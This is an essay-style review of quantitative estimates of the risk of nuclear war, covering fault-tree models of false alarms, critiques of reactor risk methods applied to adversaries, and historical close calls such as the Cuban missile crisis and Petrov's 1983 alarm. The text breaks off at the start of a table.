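Hellman wrote in 2008 that he had found no earlier study estimating the failure rate of deterrence. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, had already modelled one way it could fail, tracing the steps from a false alarm to a launch that one side believes is retaliation. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted a policy of "launch on warning", which in practice means being ready to act on less evidence. From American false-alarm records, they concluded that under this policy an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.

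The 50% is the chance of a severe false alarm once a crisis is already under way, and leaders might still decide not to launch. With Hellman's rate of one crisis every 50 years, it becomes a 1% chance each year of a severe false alarm during a crisis. The yearly risk of war from this cause would then be 1% multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on the alarm.

The danger of a false alarm depends on whether operators can identify it as false before leaders have to decide. If the time needed to do this follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes, and leaders have w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

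e^(−w/y)

Suppose that y, the average time it takes to resolve a false alarm, is 3.5 minutes. If American leaders have about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, only 0.3% of false alarms will last long enough to force a decision. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast, leaders have just over three minutes, and about 40% of false alarms will last that long. At 149 false alarms a year, there would be about 12 in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would last past the deadline is about 4% if they all indicated land-based missiles, and 99% if they all indicated missiles from a nearby submarine.

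### A model of inadvertent war

The inputs in that example come from a larger model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The paper estimates the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The estimate leaves out deliberate first strikes and accidental or unauthorized launches.

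They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means several things must all happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The main branches follow the American warning system. When one type of sensor detects a possible attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. In calm periods, an inadvertent war requires both a false alarm that gets through all these stages and a decision to launch. In a crisis, an unresolved alarm from one type of sensor might be enough. A third branch covers a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

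False alarms arrive in the model as Poisson processes, so the arithmetic is simple. At an OR gate the rates add up. At an AND gate, the rate of alarms is multiplied by the probability of each further condition. If xᵢ is the yearly rate of one type of alarm and pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on are the chances of the conditions that would turn it into a war, then

yearly rate of war = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

and the annual probability is 1 − exp(−rate), as for any constant hazard rate.

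Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range instead of a single value. The main ones were:

- **Crises:** between 0% and 6% a year, most likely 2%, each lasting 13 to 30 days.
- **Less serious false alarms:** 43 to 255 display conferences a year, the American range for 1977–1983.
- **More serious false alarms:** zero or two threat conferences a year, from the same records.
- **Chance that a leader launches after a false alarm reaches the final stage:** anything from 0% to 100%, averaging 50% in a crisis and 33% in calm periods.

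A computer then drew a value for each input at random, calculated the risk of war and repeated this 10,000 times. The median was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. The mean is higher because a minority of draws gave very high risks. In a second version, "Safe Calm", leaders never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. This lowered the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%, with a 90% range of 0.001% to 5%.

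Roughly half of the risk in the main version comes from crises, although the average inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis per year. The other half depends on whether leaders would believe an attack warning that came when there was no political tension. Analysts disagree about this, and there is very little evidence.

### What drives the spread

Barrett and colleagues found that the width of their range depended mainly on how long leaders have to decide, how often serious false alarms occur, whether an alarm points to submarines or land-based missiles, and how likely leaders are to launch. Uncertainty about nuclear terrorism made little difference, because ordinary false alarms are much more common.

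There is hardly any evidence for the last of the main factors. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate launch after a false warning. It happened in Russia in 1995, when radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and Russia did not launch. To estimate the probability of a launch, they first treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the one case, which gives an average of one in three. They had no cases for crises, so they kept the even spread, which has an average of one in two. These are standard ways to represent ignorance, but they put a high chance of launch into the model before there is any evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such methods probably overestimate some inputs, but also note that the model leaves out many ways a war could start.

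With the same method, the number of false alarms in calm periods has little effect on the estimated yearly rate, as with Hellman's initiating events. If n serious alarms have occurred and none has reached the final stage, the average estimate of the chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2). A country with two serious alarms a year for 37 years would have had 74, giving a chance of 1 in 76 per alarm, or one alarm at the final stage every 38 years. With one alarm a year, the chance would be 1 in 39, or one every 39 years. The two rates are almost the same because fewer harmless alarms are also weaker evidence that alarms are harmless. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their results.

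The data are also old, because the American command that runs the warning system stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russia's system works much like the American one. They also left out some routes to war. For example, RAND, an American research organization, considers a false indication of attack from Russia's "Dead Hand", an automated system that allows a launch without real-time orders from national leaders.

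The model is more useful for comparing safety measures, since many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of the comparison. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year, and if both did, to 0.3%. If both kept their forces off alert half the time, without the other side being able to tell when, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Ranking these measures doesn't require knowing whether the starting risk is 0.1% or 2%, though the ranking could be wrong if the model exaggerates the danger from short warning times.

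### Comparing the results

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) looked back over 66 years and considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and put the expected probability of nuclear war over the whole period at more than 50%. If the risk had been constant, that would be just over 1% a year.

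| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, third step | Any nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% a year |
| Hellman, fourth step | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% a year |
| Wallace and colleagues | False alarm severe enough to trigger an attack | About 50% per lengthy crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues, main version | US or Russian launch on a false alarm, at any time | Median 0.9% a year; 90% range 0.02–7% |
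| Barrett and colleagues, "Safe Calm" | US or Russian launch on a false alarm, during a crisis | Median 0.3% a year; 90% range 0.001–5% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by any of three routes | Over 50% in 66 years |

Several of these figures are close to 1% a year, which is also Hellman's later estimate for full-scale war from all causes. But they measure different things, so their similarity doesn't do much to confirm them. If inadvertent war alone has a risk of 0.9% a year and the total is 1%, then almost none of the danger comes from deliberate escalation, which is mostly what Hellman's Cuban chain describes. The estimates also share evidence. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, using his one crisis in 50 years (2% a year) as the most likely value and his three initiating events as the maximum. They took their false-alarm data and much of their timing model from Wallace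 and colleagues. If Hellman's 2% is wrong, the "Safe Calm" result is wrong by about the same proportion.

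## Whether reactor risk methods work for deliberate opponents

Hellman and Barrett's team took their method from engineers who assess nuclear reactors. A method that works for reactor failures may mislead when the danger comes from somebody's decision, because an enemy government or a terrorist group may deliberately look for weak points in the safety systems.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a severe accident was at commercial nuclear plants, which had never had one. Earlier estimates had varied widely. The Commission now planned to add up the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, a Commission official, came to accept the plan but was uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins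 of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The study took three years and cost about four million dollars. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction, forward from a first failure such as a burst cooling pipe. An event tree branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The team used fault trees to estimate the chance that each system fails, based on data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error.

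The team estimated that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, the yearly chance was 1 in 200. They thought their probabilities might be off by a factor of five in either direction. They also warned against multiplying the per-reactor figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because reactors built over the next 25 years would differ from the existing ones. Nye made much the same objection to projecting a constant risk of war over thousands of years.

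In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the work, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they were sure the stated error bounds were far too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had not dealt properly with common-cause failures, in which one underlying fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards.

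Suppose two safety systems each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. They fail together one time in a million if their failures are independent, but one time in 1,000 if the same fault always disables both. Rasmussen's team dealt with some cases like this by taking the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about 1 in 32,000, though nothing about the plant justifies that figure. For the failure of a reactor's emergency shutdown system, the two extremes differed by a factor of a million, and Lewis and colleagues called the averaging "most deplorable". They described a shared fault at the Kahl reactor in Germany, where all the new relays in the shutdown circuit had the same defect because their plastic coating had not cured properly.

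Other faults made the study too pessimistic. The team could not quantify how well operators improvise during an accident, as operators did in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Commission later said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

### How the prediction has held up

In March 1979, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It remains the only core melt at an American water-cooled power plant in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 22%, so the accident doesn't refute his estimate. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is also just inside his team's range. But the record is a weak test, because a single melt in that time is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 a year.

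The American record of reactor melts counts against some of the more optimistic estimates. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. If the melt rate were 12 times lower than the study's estimate, the chance of at least one American melt by now would be about 2%. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis Committee, had doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a melt rate well below the limit set by experience.

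In 2011, a single tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. If each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down that year, the chance of all three doing so would have been 1 in 8 trillion. The 1975 analysis was weakest on common-cause failures like this one, which are a larger problem for deterrence.

### What reactors have that deterrence lacks

PRA works best when the parts of a system have been tested many times. Rasmussen's team defended their fault trees with 50 comparisons in which predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of observed rates. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these comparisons were for simple systems such as meters and switches. Parts of a nuclear arsenal can be tested in the same way. For example, American designers must show that if a weapon's explosive goes off at one point by accident, the chance of a nuclear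 yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million.

Engineers can test a reactor part many times to learn how often it fails, but nobody can test a president's decisions that way. Hellman concedes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary by degree and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues had to guess how likely a leader is to launch, and better radar data would not have removed the need to guess.

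Reactors also obey fixed physical laws. Uranium fuel melts at about 5,000°F, and the heat from radioactive decay falls along a known curve. Publishing a pump's failure rate doesn't change the rate, but governments change in response to what they learn, as Nye argued. After the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline.

Engineers can keep many reactor failures from happening together by putting pumps in different rooms or running them on different power supplies. Safeguards against nuclear war are harder to separate because a crisis strains all of them at once. If three safeguards each miss 10% of serious false alarms, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same alarm one time in 1,000. But suppose 5% of alarms come during a crisis, when each safeguard misses 60%, and each misses about 7.4% at other times. Each safeguard still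 misses 10% on average, but all three now miss 1.1% of alarms, 11 times as many as before. Barrett and colleagues allowed for some of this dependence by giving crises their own branch.

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their study, so they did not apply their method to deliberate opponents. Lewis and colleagues called the omission "deliberate, and proper" because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

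### An opponent who adapts

A defender who treats the probability of an attack as fixed can choose the wrong defence. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people in city A or 60,000 in city B. The defender can cut deaths by 90% in one city or by 50% in both. Experts look at the undefended cities and estimate a 90% chance that the attacker will choose A and a 10% chance of B.

| Defence | Deaths if A is attacked | Deaths if B is attacked | Expected deaths with fixed 90/10 odds | Deaths if the attacker sees the defence |
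|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at A | 10,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| All at B | 100,000 | 6,000 | 90,600 | 100,000 |
| Split | 50,000 | 30,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

If the odds of attack are treated as fixed, putting all the defences into A looks best by a wide margin. But an attacker who sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to B, and 60,000 people will die instead of the expected 15,000. Splitting the defences between A and B would have been better. Revising the odds after the switch doesn't solve the problem, because if the defender moves everything to B, the attacker will go back to A.

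The probability of an attack is therefore partly a result of the defence, which is what deterrence relies on.

### The dispute over terrorism models

American officials faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment based on reactor risk methods. It covered 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, and used an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the production of the agent and the detection of the attack. Experts supplied the probabilities, and a full tree for one agent needed at least 5,448 of them. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the model treated every terrorist decision as a random event.

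A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee objected that the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. In such a model, a vaccine that made one agent nearly harmless would not make terrorists any less likely to use it. The committee advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until the Department had corrected its faults.

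The committee offered several alternatives. One kept the event tree but turned each of the terrorists' choices into a decision, so that they always took the branch with the highest expected damage. Another had three stages. The defender chooses a defence d, the attacker observes it and chooses an attack a, and the defender then responds with the best available mitigation m. The defender looks for the d that gives

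min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − damage avoided(d, a, m)]

In the two-city example, which has no third stage, this rule picks the split defence. The committee acknowledged that the approach is very conservative because it prepares for the worst attack the opponent could choose.

The Department's model had a simpler relative, the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized this formula as a guide to protecting infrastructure in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008). He then joined Gerald Brown, who had served on the 2008 committee, to criticize PRA for terrorism more broadly in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They imagine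 an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and always chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts call most likely never happen, however good the experts are.

Keeping the analysis secret isn't enough to fix this, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. If both sides know only this, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance it won't, in which case the attacker will try A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

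Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invent a history in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, because elite attackers had mostly used A and ordinary ones had mostly used B. Within each group, B was about twice as likely to succeed. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push attackers towards B and make matters worse. The record of nuclear crises may have a similar bias, since leaders presumably pushed hardest when they expected the other side to back down.

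Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the Department of Homeland Security's approach in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is no different in this respect from an earthquake or a machine. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The Department promised to adopt all of the committee's recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable".

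Ezell is right that the rules of probability still apply. An analyst could estimate a separate probability of attack for each possible defence, which would give the right answer in the two-city example. But the analyst would need a model of how the attacker chooses, which the 2006 assessment lacked. Brown and Cox go too far when they say that nobody can produce valid probabilities for an attacker who knows more than the analyst. They calculate one themselves, a 40% chance that the attacker will discover that B won't work.

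### Estimating what an opponent will do

Adversarial risk analysis turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs, works out what the opponent would do in each case, and combines the results into a probability for each action. The analyst then repeats this for each possible defence. Unlike classical game theory, which usually assumes that both sides share much of this information, the method lets the analyst be unsure about it.

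In the two-city example, suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker will see the defences. If s is the chance that the attacker will see them, and an attacker who doesn't will follow the original 90/10 odds, the expected deaths are

all at A: 60,000s + 15,000(1 − s)

split: 50,000s + 48,000(1 − s)

Putting everything into A and splitting are equally good when s is about 77%. The defender should put everything into A if s is lower and split if it is higher. Using fixed odds amounts to setting s to zero, and using the worst-case rule amounts to setting it to 100%, so both can give the wrong answer when the true value is in between.

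The 2023 National Academies study suggests that adversarial risk analysis may work best with a few opponents whose goals and capabilities are fairly well known, such as North Korea threatening the United States, and would be harder to use against opportunistic terrorists. That makes nuclear deterrence a better candidate than bioterrorism, but analysts have rarely applied the method to complex problems, and it can require a lot of computing. The study describes game theory as the standard approach to intelligent adversaries, though one limited by how much analysts know about the adversaries' knowledge, goals and resources.

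### Raising the risk on purpose

Terrorism models are built on the assumption that the defender wants to minimize risk, but in a nuclear crisis a government may want to raise it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a full-scale war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A government can more credibly threaten a step, such as a blockade, that could escalate into a war neither side wants. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which the danger of slipping grows with every step.

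A simple version of the argument shows why it matters for PRA. Suppose that losing the dispute would cost the opponent v, that war would cost L, and that the chance of war is r. The opponent should back down once r × L is greater than v, or when

r > v/L

If a government considers war 50 times as bad as losing the dispute, backing down becomes its better choice once the risk of war exceeds 2%. An opponent that understands this may keep escalating until the risk reaches that level, which takes about four steps if each carries a 0.5% risk of war. If better safeguards halve the risk of each step, the opponent can take eight steps, and the total risk hardly changes. An analyst who held the number of steps fixed would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had halved the total risk.

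The offset would probably be incomplete, because leaders can't measure the risk precisely and safeguards also prevent accidents in quiet periods. But neither side knows exactly when the other will back down, so two governments that both use this tactic could push the risk well above what either intended. The tactic also weakens some of the safety measures that Barrett and colleagues compared. For example, a government that had moved its submarines away from an opponent's coast could send them back to apply pressure.

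Schelling also identified a way governments can raise the risk unintentionally. According to the National Academies, he argued in 1958 that America could make itself less safe by threatening Soviet nuclear forces. If each side believes it would do better by striking first, and fears that the other believes the same, either might attack in a crisis. In a model with a fixed probability of Soviet attack, every missile that America could destroy would appear as a gain in safety.

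### One overall figure or narrower questions

The 2023 study does not rule out PRA for nuclear war. According to the study, the method gives the problem a clear structure, but analysts would struggle to identify all the scenarios and estimate their probabilities and consequences. More research might even increase the uncertainty, for example by revealing a new way for the system to fail.

Hellman showed the committee a simpler way to estimate the overall risk. He starts with an upper limit of 1% a day, which is clearly too high because it would leave less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without war. His lower limit is one in a million a year, which he considers clearly too low. He moves each limit inwards by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer easily rule it out. The committee thought this approach deserved further investigation, but noted that it relies on intuition,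 has the usual problems of expert judgement and has had little testing.

An order-of-magnitude estimate based on history has one advantage over an estimate built from a long chain of events, because the historical record already includes how governments responded to each other. The historical estimate can therefore roughly indicate the risk if governments keep behaving as they have, but it can't show how they would respond to a new policy.

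The committee suggested that answers to narrower questions may be more useful to decision-makers than an estimate of the overall risk. Its examples include whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, and how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation. It also concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful, and easier to explain, than estimating the absolute risk, though it noted that analysts generally need an absolute figure to start from.

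These narrower questions are easier mainly because they leave the opponent out. Engineers can measure how often a detector picks up a radioactive source by driving one past it a thousand times. To find out how much the detector reduces the risk of nuclear terrorism, they would also need to know whether smugglers would use a different crossing.

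## Close calls and the testimony of those involved

The estimates built from chains of events all depend on the chance that a crisis or a false alarm leads to war, which nobody has measured. Close calls, incidents that went part of the way towards nuclear war and stopped, are the nearest thing to direct evidence about it. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A run of 66 tails leaves the odds of heads very uncertain, but Hellman argues that we can learn more from how the coin landed, because a coin that teetered on its edge before falling on tails is more worrying than one that dropped flat.

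Using close calls to estimate the probability of nuclear war requires judging how close each one came to war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents, the largest such dataset they knew of, but didn't estimate a probability from it because that would have required these judgments. Experts disagree about them, as did even the people who took part in the most famous incident.

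### The odds in October 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and after nearly two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. According to Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, the president put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said at a conference in 1987 that he and his colleagues had not thought there was "any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, remembered leaving the White House one evening and fearing he would never see another Saturday night.

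These statements may not all describe the same event. In his Stanford University handout, Hellman admits that none of them specifically mentions the first use of a nuclear weapon. Some could refer to a conventional war between the superpowers, and McNamara's sounds more like full-scale nuclear war. Kennedy also gave different odds on different days. In 2022, Hellman added that participants had reasons to play down the danger at some times and to exaggerate it at others.

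### What came out later

None of the Americans knew that four Soviet submarines heading for Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October, American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and the temperature on board had passed 120°F.

Two main accounts describe what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans and die themselves. According to Orlov, whose account the National Security Archive published in translation, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers and decided to surface. One of those officers was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of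 staff.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, told the story differently in 2012. In his account, B-59 had already surfaced when American planes flew low over it with searchlights and gunfire. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov, still up on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and that neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov described a shocked and blinded captain but avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo.

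B-59's communications officer later said that the crew had never been close to launching the torpedo intentionally. Sources also disagree on whether the crew could have launched it without orders from Moscow. Even so, *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion.

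The Americans also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. This came out only in 1992. Kennedy and most of his advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and his staff had drafted a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. McNamara later said that an invasion force would "almost surely" have been attacked with nuclear weapons and that the United States would have had to respond with its own.

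Soviet records are less clear than McNamara's account. The defence ministry drafted an order allowing General Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to use the weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order received only one of the two signatures it needed. But Hellman points out that Pliyev almost certainly could physically have used the weapons without permission, because the Soviet Union had not yet fitted them with electronic locks.

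### Whether to discount the low estimates

Because of these discoveries, Hellman sets aside Bundy's 1% estimate and Dillon's denial, and starts his range for the probability of nuclear use at 10%. His case against Dillon is strong. In 1987, Dillon recalled that an invasion had seemed more and more necessary, but also that he had seen no real nuclear risk. The battlefield weapons make it very hard to believe both.

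Bundy's figure could survive if he thought an invasion was very unlikely. The chance of nuclear use by this route is

chance of invasion × chance that Soviet troops respond with nuclear weapons

If McNamara was right that a nuclear response was almost certain, Bundy's 1% implies that the chance of invasion was no more than about 1%. A 10% chance of invasion and a 50% chance of a nuclear response would give a 5% chance of nuclear war. Reaching Hellman's minimum of 10% through invasion alone would take a 20% chance of invasion or a more likely nuclear response. Kennedy's behaviour suggests he was reluctant to attack. He had agreed in advance to bomb any missile site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but when one did, on 27 October, he held back.

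Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, the chance of B-59 using its torpedo was around 25%, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. That is a rough way to estimate a probability, particularly when witnesses disagree about whether the captain's order came close to being carried out. But even a 5% chance would make Bundy's estimate too low.

Hellman is therefore right to move away from 1%, though a minimum of 3% or 5% would be as easy to defend as 10%. He also uses the discoveries of hidden weapons selectively. Kennedy knew no more about those weapons than Bundy did, so if the discoveries raise the low estimates, they should raise the high one too, unless Kennedy was too pessimistic to begin with. Stigler (2016) allows for that possibility in *The Danger of False Peril*, an article on exaggerated threats.

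The peaceful outcome can't settle who was right. Suppose someone considered Bundy's 1% and the middle of Kennedy's range, about 42%, equally likely to be correct. The chance of a peaceful outcome was 99% if Bundy was right and 58% if Kennedy was. By Bayes's theorem, once the crisis ended without war, the person should give Bundy's figure a 63% chance of being correct and Kennedy's 37%. Their estimate of the danger falls only from 21% to 16%.

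### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defence, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 220 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The officers handling the alarm had concluded within six minutes that it was false. According to most accounts, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found that test data had reached the live displays for reasons nobody could explain. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms, and bomber crews prepared to take off.

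On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it to his superiors, while Lundgren writes that he reported it as a false alarm, against standard procedure. Petrov had no technical proof that it was false, but he later explained that the system was only months old, that nobody would start a war with just five missiles, and that he had a funny feeling in his gut.

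That November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. They moved some of their members to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. Gates called the episode potentially one of the most dangerous of the Cold War, but historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were and whether they came close to attacking.

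Barrett's team used the 1995 rocket launch to estimate how often leaders act on a false alarm. The rocket looked on Russian radar like a submarine missile meant to blind it before a larger attack. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorize a launch. Norway had told Russia about the rocket in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the radar operators. The alarm ended when Russian satellites detected no further launches. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched its weapons, but the historian Francis Gavin, in *How Dangerous?* (2020), thinks it arguable that there has been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

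### Two readings of the same incident

A close call can mean that the system nearly failed or that its safeguards worked. Sagan takes the first view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. He argues that complicated safety systems can fail in ways their designers don't foresee. Sometimes a safeguard itself creates the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard post in Minnesota mistook a bear for an intruder and raised an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm set off the wrong siren, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway.

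Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. He attributes the world's survival to prudence rather than luck.

Researchers at Chatham House, a British research institute, argue that luck has helped prevent disaster, since individuals have averted it several times, often by disobeying instructions. If so, the careful behaviour that reassures Tertrais was partly a failure of the official system. Petrov was supposed to treat the alarm as real, and a more obedient officer might have done so. Arkhipov was on only one of the four submarines, so he could not have intervened in person on the others.

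The accounts of B-59 show how much the choice between crediting a precaution and crediting luck can depend on detail. If Savitsky changed his mind after consulting two senior officers, a sensible though informal precaution worked, but it was luck if he couldn't get to the torpedo crew because someone was standing in the stairway.

### What would separate the readings

Baum and colleagues suggest asking what stopped each incident and how reliable it would be next time. Complete records of how far each false alarm got could provide part of the answer. Suppose a warning system has three checks and 1,000 false alarms. If ten alarms get past the first check and none get past the second, the first two checks have stopped every alarm and the third is still in reserve. If eight of the ten also get past the second check, only the third has prevented a disaster. Those eight successes are weak evidence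 that the third check is reliable, because a check that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping eight alarms in a row.

The American figures that Barrett's team used look more like the safer pattern, because hardly any alarms got past the first type of conference. They support Tertrais's view for American false alarms in calm periods, but they are much weaker evidence about crises. There is no comparable public record for the Soviet Union, where Petrov's alarm occurred.

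It also matters whether the check was independent of the original mistake. In 1979, the system worked as its designers had intended, because separate radars and satellites showed that there was no attack. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida after a satellite appeared while they were running a test tape. The radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the operators discovered their mistake only after the predicted time of impact had passed with no explosion. The 1962 incident is therefore much better evidence for Sagan's view than the 1979 one.

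The most useful evidence about decisions like Petrov's would be how other officers behave in the same position. If 19 out of 20 would have dismissed a warning of five missiles as a fault, his judgement was a dependable safeguard, whatever the rulebook required, but if only one in five would have, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty. Realistic drills could give a rough answer, though officers who suspect a drill may behave differently.

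### From a list of incidents to a yearly risk

Baum and colleagues sorted their incidents into 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state knowingly strikes first after a crisis, a conventional war or a proxy war escalates, either on purpose or by accident. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack, because of a false alarm or because a weapon has gone off by accident or in the hands of terrorists or rogue officers. The total yearly rate of nuclear war is

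(rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

History gives some idea of the two rates, though they are uncertain, but almost no evidence for the two chances. The team expected to have found most of the relevant conventional wars but few of the nuclear terrorism incidents, and more American incidents than those of other countries. Some entries are hardly close calls, such as Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that doesn't exist.

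One of the 60 incidents is the Second World War, which did involve nuclear weapons. The next table spreads the other 59 over the 72 years the team considered and shows the resulting risk for different assumed chances that each one would lead to nuclear war.

| Assumed chance of escalation | Average yearly risk | Chance of no further nuclear war in 72 years |
|---|---|---|
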